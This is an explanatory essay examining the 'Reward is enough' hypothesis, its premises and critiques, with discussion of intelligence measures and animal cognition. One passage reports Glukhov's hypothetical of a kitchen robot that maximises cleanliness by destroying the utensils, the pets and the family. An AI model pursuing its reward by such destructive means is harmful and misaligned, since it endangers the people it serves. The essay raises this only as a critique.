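# Does maximising one reward produce general intelligence? The argument from instrumental subgoals

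## Rewards, subgoals and general intelligence

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The reward might be the score in a video game or, for an animal described in the same terms, relief from hunger. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single reward, in a world as complicated as the natural one, could be enough to produce general intelligence.

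The idea is appealing because an animal that wants only to stay alive still has to find food, avoid predators and cope with rivals, and an animal that does all of this well starts to look generally intelligent. Whether it is depends on whether competence at the subgoals of one reward amounts to competence at many different rewards. These two kinds of competence are easy to confuse, so the terms need careful definition. Silver and colleagues' example of a squirrel that lives on nuts can introduce them.

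### The agent and its environment

An agent is a system that makes decisions, and its environment is everything else. At each time step, an agent such as a squirrel receives an observation (the smell of an acorn, the sight of a jay, an ache in one paw) and chooses an action. The environment then changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance, and produces the next observation. In the notation of Silver and colleagues, the history H_t is the sequence of observations and actions up to time t. The agent is a function that turns the history into an action, A_t = α(H_t). The environment is a function that turns the history, the action and a random element η_t into the next observation, O_{t+1} = ε(H_t, A_t, η_t).

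Each observation includes a reward, R_t, which is a single number that measures progress towards a goal at that moment. For a squirrel whose goal is to stay fed, it might be high when the stomach is full and low when it is empty. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each history, or for each state of the world if the agent can see the state.

Only the part of the squirrel that makes decisions counts as the agent. The squirrel's legs, teeth, eyes and stomach belong to the environment, along with the trees, the weather and other squirrels. A sprained paw is therefore a change in the environment, and the same agent has to adapt to it much as it would adapt to snow. The reward also comes from outside the agent, even when its source is the squirrel's stomach.

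The agent's task is to maximise its return, the reward it accumulates over time. Because chance plays a part, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes. Reward can be added up over time in several ways, and the choice can change which agent does better. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare two agents. One quickly learns to earn 0.9 at every step. The other explores for 80 steps, earning an average of 0.2, then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36. On these figures the explorer draws level at step 640, and by step 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900.

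Which of them is better depends on how much the distant future counts. A common method, called discounting, multiplies a reward i steps ahead by γ^i, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. The agent in effect plans about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, which here is 20. If each step is a day, a squirrel with this discount has almost no reason to bury nuts in October to eat in February.

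### Optimal and learned policies

An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy. The environment and the reward determine which policies are optimal, whether or not any animal or program ever finds one. A learned policy is the one a particular learner has after a particular period of experience.

Choosing the action with the best next reward can fail to maximise total reward, even in a trivial world. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest, which gives a small reward, or climb, which gives none. Once at the top, it always slides down on the next step and receives sixteen times the reward for resting on that step. All rewards halve from one step to the next, so the total stays finite. Climbing at every opportunity earns a little over five times as much reward as resting forever. A simple learner might keep a table of what it observed,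 what it did and what reward came next. Nine times in ten it picks the action with the best record for the next reward, and otherwise it acts at random. This learner settles at the bottom of the slide, and more practice doesn't help because it only looks one reward ahead. An agent that adds up its estimates for the next two rewards learns to climb.

Burying a nut resembles climbing the slide because the squirrel gives up a meal now for a better one later. A hungry learner may therefore not discover burying, even though it is optimal.

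Limited capacity widens the gap between what an optimal agent would need and what a real agent learns. Silver and colleagues describe an agent with limited memory or a limited number of neurons, in a world that carries on while it deliberates. In their example, a lion attacks while the agent is still deciding whether to run. The best policy that fits into a squirrel's brain may fall well short of the best possible policy, and the policy the squirrel actually learns may be worse still. Showing that an optimal forager would need, say, a good memory for places therefore does not show that any real forager will acquire one.

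### Final goals and instrumental subgoals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental subgoal because doing so helps it achieve another goal. If a squirrel's final goal is to stay fed, then hiding nuts, remembering where they are and keeping rivals away from them are instrumental subgoals. Subgoals can have their own subgoals. The squirrel digs holes so that it can bury nuts, and it buries nuts so that it can eat in winter.

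One way to tell whether a goal is instrumental or final is to see whether the agent still pursues it when it no longer serves another goal. Suppose somebody keeps a feeder full all winter. A squirrel that buried nuts only in order to eat later should stop once it has worked this out. If it keeps burying them, then burying has become a final goal for it, or a habit with no further purpose, even though its reward hasn't changed. The final goal, if there is one, is a feature of the learned policy, so it can differ from the reward, which defines the task.

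Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, summarise a 2016 post in which Sutton asks whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything. Sutton adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way helps an observer understand its behaviour. A squirrel clearly has goals by this definition.

The most important distinction for the argument is between a subgoal that an agent reaches on the way to its reward and a goal that it could pursue if asked. The squirrel digs well when it has a spare nut, the ground is soft and no jay is watching. If someone wanted it to dig a row of evenly spaced holes and leave them empty, it would be physically able to. But hunger shaped how its policy responds to observations, and the policy has no input for such a request. Under that policy, the squirrel will presumably never dig the row. It may learn to, given time, if the experimenter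 rewards it with food for each well-placed hole. A goal-conditioned agent takes a goal as an input and acts to achieve it, so one that digs competently could dig the row without further training.

Legg and Hutter use the example of training animals with food to explain why one reward channel is less restrictive than it sounds. The animal always wants the treat, so in a narrow sense its goal never changes, but in a broader sense the goal is flexible, because the trainer can make the treat depend on a trick or a puzzle. (They considered telling agents their goals in language but rejected this as assuming too much, since explaining things directly to a dog or a cat does little.) However, the flexibility comes from the trainer changing the environment, and a dog that has learned to roll over for treats has not thereby learned to fetch.

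### Two definitions of general intelligence

From here on, general intelligence means the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals in different circumstances. Silver and colleagues define it in nearly the same way, drawing on an older definition of intelligence by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

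The word "computational" in McCarthy's definition excludes physical abilities such as strong legs and sharp teeth. A squirrel with a broken leg gathers fewer nuts but may decide just as well as before, which is consistent with counting the body as part of the environment. McCarthy thought that intelligence comes in varying kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines, and he refused to treat "is this machine intelligent?" as a yes-or-no question. His definition has no rule for counting goals, so it gives no way to rank a squirrel that does one thing superbly against an animal that does twenty things fairly well.

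Legg and Hutter supply such a rule. They started, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) recounts, from a survey of some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. From these they distilled the idea of an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then they turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

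The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent, represented by its policy: a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history.
- μ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after each possible history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The cap keeps every return finite, so there is no need for a separate discount.
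- V(π, μ) is the expected return of agent π in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Every extra bit of program halves it. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.
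- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In a toy version of the sum with three environments, of complexity 3, 5 and 10 bits, the weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full return of 1 in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. An agent that earns 0.5 in all three scores about 0.079, some eighty times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, below the crude table-keeping learner that climbs the slide only by chance, because that learner picks up simple regularities wherever it finds them, while Deep Blue only plays chess.

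The formula has one reward in each environment, but it covers many rewards in total, because the rule μ generates the reward along with the observations. A forest that rewards eating nuts and the same forest rewarding pebbles in a pile are two different environments, with separate terms in the sum. A squirrel whose policy is perfect for nuts gets the maximum return in the first. In the second, it gets only what it earns by knocking pebbles together by accident, unless it notices what is now rewarded and changes its behaviour. The agent isn't told which forest it is in and has to find out from the rewards, so the measure favours agents that can learn new goals over agents with a large stock of fixed skills. A high return in one environment is a single term in the sum and does not by itself imply anything about the other terms.

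The measure has serious faults as a practical tool. No program can compute K in general, and Legg and Hutter are clear that they offer a definition, not a test. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists two further problems. First, the measure depends on the reference computer. Changing the computer shifts K by at most a constant number of bits, but a shift of just 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Second, the measure heavily favours simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits account for nearly the whole score.

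This tilt towards simple environments is a problem for any argument about animals. A forest with weather, predators and rivals would surely need a program far longer than 100 bits, so an animal's performance there barely affects its score. Legg and Hutter themselves doubt that a human would do especially well, because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. The formula also weights environments by complexity, which is different from difficulty. An enormously complex forest would be very easy if the squirrel got food whatever it did. The formula's form is its most useful feature here, because it makes explicit that generality means doing well across many rewards.

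Not everyone accepts goals as the right starting point for defining intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, examines six kinds of definition, from IQ scores to predictive ability, and says that none of the existing proposals is widely accepted. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, treats skill at achieving goals as only one aspect of intelligence, which he describes as open-ended and impossible to capture in a single number. If Goertzel is right, an agent could excel at every goal and we would still not have fully measured its intelligence. But Silver and colleagues argue in terms of goals, so it is reasonable to judge their argument in those terms first.

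### The reward hypothesis

So far we have assumed that a goal can take the form of a reward. In reinforcement learning, this assumption is called the reward hypothesis. In Sutton's 2004 wording, reproduced in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the hypothesis was originally meant to organise thinking about goals. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether it is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

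Silver and colleagues warn against confusing the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can express every goal, with their own reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is about which abilities arise in an agent that pursues just one reward. A squirrel might become very clever in pursuit of food even if some human goals can't be expressed as rewards.

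## The argument that one reward is enough

People and animals do many things that we call intelligent, such as recognising faces, planning routes and remembering where food is. Silver and colleagues ask what could enable a single agent to do them all. AI researchers have often given each ability its own objective, such as labelling the objects in a picture for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues propose replacing these objectives with one reward, and argue for this mainly through examples.

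### The squirrel, the kitchen robot and the pebble collector

The squirrel's reward is a full stomach, and the kitchen robot's is a clean kitchen, perhaps as judged by a person who inspects it now and then. The two agents presumably need similar abilities, but for different reasons.

| Ability | Why the squirrel needs it | Why the kitchen robot needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | To identify good nuts | To tell clean utensils from dirty ones |
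| Knowledge | To understand nuts | To understand utensils |
| Motor control | To collect nuts | To handle utensils |
| Memory | To recall where it hid nuts | To recall where utensils are |
| Planning | To choose where to hide nuts | (not on the authors' list) |
| Language | (not on the authors' list) | To predict mess from conversation |
| Social intelligence | To bluff about its hiding places so that nobody steals from them | To encourage young children to make less mess |

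The rewards are simple, but the environment makes some of these abilities harder than they look. Handling a nut depends on the squirrel's muscles and any injuries, the shape of the nut, the branch or soil under it, and the weather. The robot has to recognise a fork when it is half hidden, caked in food or damaged.

The third example has a deliberately unpromising reward, +1 for each round pebble the agent collects. Silver and colleagues suggest that to do this well, the agent may need to recognise, handle and store pebbles, find its way to beaches and understand how tides move pebbles. It may also need to persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent technology for collecting them or build a pebble-collecting corporation.

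This list is longer than the squirrel's partly because a squirrel can eat only so much, while the agent can always collect another pebble. How many abilities the agent needs therefore depends on how much reward we expect it to earn. A robot that walks along a beach with a bucket can collect a fair number of pebbles with very few skills. It needs the corporation only if we expect it to match the best possible pebble collector.

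Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, objects to the kitchen example. Silver and colleagues write that behaviour which maximises cleanliness "must therefore yield all these abilities". Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that it could equally yield a robot that keeps the kitchen permanently clean by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Preventing this takes rules from a human designer, so part of the intelligence comes from the designer. The objection shows that a reward doesn't guarantee the particular abilities on the list, since a robot that had killed the children would not need to encourage them to be tidy. It is weaker against the general claim, because overpowering a household would also take perception, planning and some understanding of people.

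### From subgoals to general intelligence

The argument about general intelligence takes up only two paragraphs of the 2021 paper. Silver and colleagues note that other researchers measure general intelligence across a set of environments with different goals, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. They propose that maximising a single reward in one complex environment could instead be enough to produce it. An animal's life is so varied that the animal may have to achieve a vast variety of subgoals, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing, to get enough food or to reproduce. If an artificial agent's experience is as rich, a goal like battery life or survival may require just as wide a variety of subgoals. They conclude that maximising reward "should therefore be enough to yield an artificial general intelligence".

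The full argument, including the claims that the authors make elsewhere in the paper, needs five premises.

1. Expressibility premise: one scalar reward can represent the agent's goal, such as keeping its battery charged.
2. Richness premise: in a complex world, an agent can earn high reward only if it can achieve a wide variety of subgoals.
3. Transfer premise: an agent that can achieve those subgoals can also achieve many other goals.
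4. Robustness premise: almost any other reward would call for similar abilities.
5. Learnability premise: a learning agent can actually reach high reward in such a world.

If expressibility, richness and transfer all hold, an agent that earns high reward for staying charged in a complex world is generally intelligent. If robustness also holds, this conclusion extends to almost any reward. If learnability holds too, the argument offers a way to build such an agent.

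Silver and colleagues state the expressibility premise for "a wide variety of goals". They point out that a single number can combine several objectives with different weights or reflect a taste for risk, and that feedback from a person can cover goals too vague to write down. The argument needs very little of this. If some human goal doesn't fit into a number, a designer can use battery life. (*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects that an agent with one number may not learn to handle conflicting objectives.)

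The paper also states the richness premise, but more confidently in some places than in others. According to the introduction, any behaviour that maximises reward in a complex environment "must necessarily exhibit those abilities", while in the passage on general intelligence the environment only "may" require them. Without a rich environment, an agent could earn its reward with one simple strategy, and the argument would lack the variety of subgoals it relies on.

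"Reward is enough" suggests the robustness premise, which is that the route to general intelligence "may in fact be quite robust to the choice of reward signal". A squirrel that maximised its survival time, or minimised its pain, would still have to see, move and handle things. If the premise is false, one reward could still be enough, but somebody would have to find the right one.

The transfer premise, that an agent which achieves something as a subgoal will also achieve it as a goal, is the only one that "Reward is enough" leaves unstated. The paper defines general intelligence in terms of goals, but its evidence is about subgoals, and it moves from one to the other with the word "therefore". A robot that opens doors well on its way to a charging socket may not open one on request, just as the squirrel would not dig its row of empty holes. The paper may be counting subgoals as goals. It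 would then not need the transfer premise, but the robot's "general intelligence" would cover only things that help to charge its battery.

"Reward is enough" comes closest to an argument for transfer when it discusses generalisation, which means applying the solution of one problem to another. A fruit-eating animal may come across a new tree every day, get injured, or face a drought or an invasive species, and it has to adapt what it learned in old situations to these new ones. This is a good reason to expect flexibility about means, but the animal's goal in every case is still to get fruit.

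Two of the four authors, Silver and Sutton, later put the claim more cautiously. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that "there is an argument" that a single reward may be sufficient for broadly capable intelligence. They concede that pursuing one reward doesn't, on the surface, give people an AI that they can steer towards whatever they want. They propose letting the user's wishes change the reward. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and produce a reward that fits what the user wants. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps, and for "help me learn Spanish", on exam results.

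In a footnote, they add that the user's feedback could itself count as the single overall reward. This preserves the idea of one reward, but the argument then depends on different premises. An agent with this reward has to pursue many goals because its users have many, so the variety comes from the reward itself. The pebble collector would have to develop that variety without help from its reward.

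### Explaining intelligence and building it

Silver and colleagues make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, the reward-is-enough hypothesis, is that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. This hypothesis concerns what a successful agent does, however the agent came to do it. It therefore covers a newborn gazelle that may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything, using knowledge supplied by evolution.

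"Reward is Enough" also conjectures that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments will in practice acquire sophisticated intelligence. This conjecture depends on the learnability premise. The hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is false, in which case reward maximisation would explain the squirrel's abilities without giving engineers a way to build them.

To support its conjecture, "Reward is enough" argues that an agent that can keep adjusting its behaviour to increase its reward must eventually produce any ability its environment repeatedly calls for. But an agent can keep improving and still remain far below the best possible reward. Suppose its daily reward goes from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75, each time closing half the remaining distance to 10. It improves every day and never exceeds 10, even if a policy it never discovers would earn 100. The conclusion follows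 only if the improvements are also large enough and lead in the right direction.

"Reward is enough" doesn't claim to show that maximising one reward produces general intelligence. It offers no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, which is how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience. The authors expect the speed and extent of learning to depend on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into the learner, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. They describe the hypothetical agents as "powerful" without saying how powerful, and they leave it to other researchers to work out how to build one.

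Silver now pursues the conjecture through his own company. Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that he had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build a superintelligence that keeps learning and discovers knowledge for itself.

### One objective instead of many

Silver and colleagues give three reasons for preferring a single reward to a separate objective for each ability. One is that a single reward explains why an ability exists. A researcher who studies perception on its own can describe how an animal tells crocodiles from logs. Considering the reward also explains why the animal has this ability, which is that it helps the animal avoid being eaten.

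A single reward also covers aspects of an ability that a specialised objective tends to miss. A program that learns to label photographs might count all its mistakes equally, but mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous for an animal that is swimming. Researchers often define social intelligence as finding a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. If an opponent plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, an agent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, it gains 0.25 points a round on average, while an agent playing the equilibrium strategy gains nothing. If the opponent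 starts to adapt, the reward-maximising agent has to adapt as well, and it may have to return to playing at random.

The remaining reason is that the abilities have to work together. Turning to check for a predator takes time and energy that an animal could use for eating. If looking and eating have separate objectives, someone has to decide how to trade them off, whereas a single reward determines the trade-off. "Reward is enough" cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, as a case where maximising wins combined Go skills that researchers had struggled to integrate.

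These are good reasons to think about abilities in terms of a common reward. But engineers might still be able to train the parts separately and join them into an equally capable agent, so the reasons give more support to the claim that one reward is sufficient than to the claim that it is necessary.

### Why prediction and recorded data fall short

Silver and colleagues consider several other principles that could produce intelligence, including prediction. They argue that prediction helps an agent understand its experience but doesn't give it a way to choose actions. A squirrel that could perfectly predict the weather, the jays and the acorn crop would still need some way to decide whether to dig or eat.

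Imitation does produce actions. Their objection here is that a learner trained to copy people is mostly limited to what people already do, and can't pursue non-human goals in non-human environments. They have a similar worry about offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and never acts for itself. A huge collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to contain the steps for building a nut harvester. An agent that acts in the world can try things that aren't in the recordings, and it can find and fix the gaps in its knowledge that matter most at the time. (The authors are happy for agents to use predictions, or to learn by watching others, as a means to more reward.)

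Sutton still holds this view. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he argues that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation, partly because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate, so the agent has to keep learning about whichever part of the world it is in. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, gives the example of a drone meant to fly by echolocation. Human experts would first have to work out what artificial training data to generate for it, unless it could learn from its own flights.

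Large language models, which first learn to predict human text, complicate the case against human data. Silver and Sutton accept that these models have achieved "a sweeping level of generality", in contrast to the narrower successes of earlier reinforcement learning. They object that copying people limits performance. An agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it. They may well be right, but this objection concerns how far an agent can surpass people. General intelligence is about how many different goals an agent can achieve, and on that measure human data did better than one would expect from Silver and colleagues' argument.

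Another candidate is minimising surprise, which some neuroscientists use to explain the brain. Silver and colleagues reject it because it doesn't provide an intelligence that people can direct "towards a broad diversity of different goals in different environments". This is a reasonable test, but the pebble collector might fail it too. They could answer that a designer can retrain the collector with a different reward, but then the flexibility comes from the trainer, as it did with the dog and its treats.

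The title page of Precup's later lecture slides on the paper by Silver and colleagues reads "Reward is Enough", followed by "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough". The new slogan covers what the rival methods lack, since prediction has no goal and offline learning has no interaction. The plural "goals" could mean that an agent needs many goals in training, which would remove much of the original idea's appeal. But the slides go on to present the hypothesis in terms of a single reward, so the plural is weak evidence for that reading.

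### Is the hypothesis empty?

Some critics think the hypothesis has too little content to be wrong. In a 2021 blog post, TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, the data scientist Herbert Roitblat argues that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence and only observe repeatedly that the solutions we see are consistent with the problems having solutions. He also calls the argument circular because they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then use reward to explain intelligence. He compares this reasoning to that of the student doctor in a Molière play who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

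The charge would be correct if intelligence meant the ability to maximise reward. Chen considers that definition and finds that the version most useful for comparing agents amounts to defining intelligence as solving a complicated optimisation problem. But the 2021 paper claims that pursuing one goal can produce the ability to achieve many, a claim that could easily be false. In a world with one lever and one food tray, for example, an agent could earn the maximum reward while being able only to press the lever.

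Silver and colleagues also answer the charge in their paper. They acknowledge that a designer can get any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding an agent for every grammatical sentence. Their claim is much stronger, that abilities appear when nobody has rewarded them. If we reward a squirrel only for eating and it develops a good memory for places, we have learned something about what eating requires. We would not learn this by rewarding it for remembering where its nuts are, because we would already expect it to remember.

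Parts of the case come close to being true by definition. Silver told WIRED, in a remark reproduced in *Lessons from David Silver*, that if common sense is useful to a system, it should help the system achieve its goals, which is true of anything useful. "Reward is enough" similarly says that if an environment needs social intelligence, maximising reward will produce it. This leaves open whether the environment does need it and whether a real learner will find it.

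Roitblat also makes a comparison with the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain behaviour by the rewards that had followed similar behaviour in the past. The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner's account of language in 1959. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to suppose that some feature of the painting once led to a reward for saying "Dutch". If the person had said "crooked" or "let's get some lunch", he could have supposed a different feature and a different reward. Because this kind of explanation would fit any remark equally well, it doesn't explain why the person said "Dutch".

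Silver and colleagues say that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism because it allows an agent to build and use internal state, such as a squirrel's memory of where it buried nuts. Glukhov replies that Skinner's radical behaviourism also allowed for internal states but treated them as secondary to the history of rewards. Glukhov's reply is stronger, at least about the hypothesis. Silver and colleagues say that the hypothesis makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside, so its content can't come from internal state. Internal state matters more for the conjecture, because what an agent can learn depends on what it can remember and predict.

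A better defence against Chomsky's objection is that the designer of an artificial agent writes down the reward before training starts, so nobody can invent one later to fit whatever the agent does. This defence is much harder to apply to animals. TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who admired the paper and thought it might be a milestone, but pointed out that mammals and birds risk their lives for their young. She suggested extending the reward from "me" to "me-and-mine". Her amendment is sensible, but it also shows how people can reconcile the hypothesis with a fact that seems to contradict it if they are free to adjust the reward afterwards.

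### What would count against it

The strongest form of the hypothesis covers all abilities, so an ability that animals have but that never earned them any reward would be a problem for it. Roitblat borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice exist because arches leave gaps, although they look as though the architect designed the building around them. Some mental abilities may likewise be by-products of others. A few such cases would not contradict the more modest form of the hypothesis, which covers "most if not all abilities".

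In *Reward Is Not Enough*, an essay with almost the same title as Glukhov's, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the brain does a great deal of processing that its main reward signal doesn't train. Low-level sensory areas, for example, seem to learn purely by prediction. Silver and colleagues explicitly allow an agent to learn from such extra signals if they help it get more reward later, so evidence of this kind doesn't contradict them.

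The conjecture is hard to refute by experiment. If a learning agent spends ten years in a rich world and acquires only a few narrow skills, defenders of the conjecture can say that the agent wasn't powerful enough or needed more time. A fair test would have to fix the algorithm and the amount of experience in advance. The transfer premise is easier to test. Researchers can train an agent on one reward until it does very well, then give it a different goal and see how much it can do without further training, or how much faster it learns than an untrained agent.

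An agent that earned close to the maximum reward in a complex world without some ability that the world supposedly requires, such as language, would be strong evidence against the richness premise. But it is hard to agree on which worlds are complex enough. According to Precup's slides, the natural world is, some simulated worlds may be, and most of the environments in reinforcement learning research definitely are not. Neither the slides nor the 2021 paper gives a way to measure richness, so a defender of the hypothesis can always respond to a failed test by saying that the world was too simple.

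## Does survival or success require many abilities?

The natural world is complex enough to test the richness premise, because it is the rich environment Silver and colleagues have in mind. Their example of success in it is survival. The premise covers every agent that earns high reward in such a world, so one agent that does so with few abilities would make it false as stated.

### Bacteria, tapeworms and oaks

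Many organisms seem to succeed with few abilities. An oak in the squirrel's forest can't see, walk or plan, yet it may live for centuries, and squirrels plant its acorns. A tapeworm lives in its host's gut, surrounded by food, so it doesn't need to search for any. Silver and colleagues count reproductive success as one possible reward, and by that measure simple organisms do very well. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites estimates of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms) alive today, compared with 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people.

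Some animals also survive with few abilities. In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, Turner, Morgan and Griffiths mention jellyfish species that can't detect predators. They describe a general strategy of ignoring information and always being prepared for the worst. For example, a poisonous animal has to make its poison even when no predator is nearby, but it doesn't have to recognise predators.

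One reply is that the bacterium and the squirrel don't live in the same environment, because the body counts as part of the environment. A bacterium has no eyes to see a jay and no paws to pick up a nut, so most of what makes a forest difficult for a squirrel never affects the bacterium.

This reply is fair, but it means treating the natural world as a huge number of environments, some of them poor. We then need a way to tell which are rich without looking at how clever their inhabitants are, and that is hard to find. According to Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, microbiologists accept that the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome indicates how complex its surroundings are. This may be a good rule of thumb, but if we measure an environment's complexity by the traits of the organisms in it, we can't use that measurement to show that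 complexity produces those traits.

Organisms also shape the environments they face. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this a critically important issue in *On construction*, a chapter of his 1996 book on complexity and the mind. An agent may be able to earn high reward by choosing easier surroundings or making its own easier. The tapeworm's ancestors did roughly this when they began living inside other animals.

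Another reply is that the premise concerns the highest reward an agent could possibly earn, and a bacterium earns less than that. A bacterium that could farm, build shelters and invent antibiotics against its rivals would presumably leave even more descendants. But squirrels also fall short of the maximum, as does every other known animal. If only maximal reward counts, the foraging, fighting and fleeing that Silver and colleagues describe are no longer evidence for the premise. It becomes a claim about ideal agents that nobody has observed, and the argument needs a much stronger learnability premise, because a real agent must then get close to the ideal.

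Neither reply refutes a weaker version of the premise, which is that for some bodies in some surroundings, an agent can earn high reward only if it can do many things. An engineer needs only one such combination of body and surroundings, so the weaker version may be enough for building general intelligence. But the engineer has to know which features of an environment make many abilities necessary.

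### The environmental complexity thesis

Biologists and philosophers commonly answer that thinking is useful when the world keeps changing in ways that matter. In *Naturalism and teleology*, Godfrey-Smith (1996) calls this the environmental complexity thesis: "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with ..."

The thesis is about what cognition is for, and it doesn't imply that complexity always produces cognition. Similarly, umbrellas are for rain, but some people in wet countries wear hats or stay indoors instead. The richness premise needs the stronger claim that there is no good alternative to cognition in a complex environment.

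Turner and colleagues built a mathematical model of when the umbrella is worth having. They compare two kinds of jellyfish. One kind ignores information and always swims briskly, which protects it from predators but wastes energy when there are none. The other kind has touch receptors and flees only when it feels a strong enough cue. It saves energy, but it has to pay for the receptors, and it sometimes misses a predator or flees from nothing. The sensing jellyfish does better when

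(v_c − v_f)(1 − p)(1 − F) − (v_h − v_m)pM > ky

Here p is the probability that a predator is present. The payoffs are v_h for fleeing from a real predator, v_m for failing to flee from one, v_c for staying put when it is safe and v_f for fleeing needlessly. F is the false-alarm rate, M is the rate of missed predators, y is the quality of the sensor and k is the amount each unit of quality subtracts from the payoff. The first term is the energy saved by resting when it is safe, and the second is the harm from missed predators.

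In one of their illustrations, p is 0.25, the payoffs are 40, 0, 7 and 0.33 in the order above, and k is 1. A jellyfish that always flees scores about 10.2. A nervous jellyfish with a sensor of quality 2 flees at faint cues, so it misses only 7% of predators but also flees 31% of the time when there is no predator. It scores about 11.0 after the deduction for the sensor. A calmer jellyfish with the same sensor misses 31% of predators and flees 7% of the time when there is none. It scores about 9.8, less than if it had no sensor and always fled. Whether a sensor helps therefore depends on how the animal uses the information as well as on its environment.

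Turner and colleagues define complexity as the ratio between the harm done by the two errors. A ratio near 1 means that both errors matter about equally, and a ratio near 0 means that one matters far more, so always doing the same thing is nearly as good as sensing. High complexity does favour sensing, as the thesis predicts. However, they also simulate a change that makes predators deadlier and cuts the ratio from 0.86 to 0.43. Even in the same sea, the effect of this change on cognition depends on how well a population already detects predators. Populations that detect them well evolve to detect them even better, while those that detect them poorly lose the ability and go back to ignoring information.

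This is a problem for the richness premise, which tries to infer the required abilities from the environment. The model is also very simple. It has no learning, and it leaves out the trade-offs that arise when an animal uses one system for several tasks. At most, it explains why an animal would sense anything at all, which falls far short of explaining general intelligence.

Two decades later, in *Complexity revisited*, Godfrey-Smith still defended the value of the thesis, but he regretted tying it to a broader theory about how explanations in different fields appeal either to the environment or to the organism's internal features. He was replying partly to Fred Keijzer and Argyris Arnellos, who question whether environmental complexity best explains how animals first came to have coordinated senses and muscles. If the need to coordinate a large body came first, some cognitive mechanisms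 may owe little to the complexity of the environment.

### Many specialists or one generalist

Even if an environment demands many abilities, an animal could meet the demand with a collection of specialised mechanisms. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have long argued that minds consist largely of such mechanisms. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) summarises the case. When a problem recurs predictably over many generations, natural selection favours a dedicated solution that works quickly and with little effort. A general problem-solver has to learn each solution slowly, makes mistakes while learning and may need a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. Separate mechanisms may also be easier to evolve, since selection can add or change one without disturbing the others.

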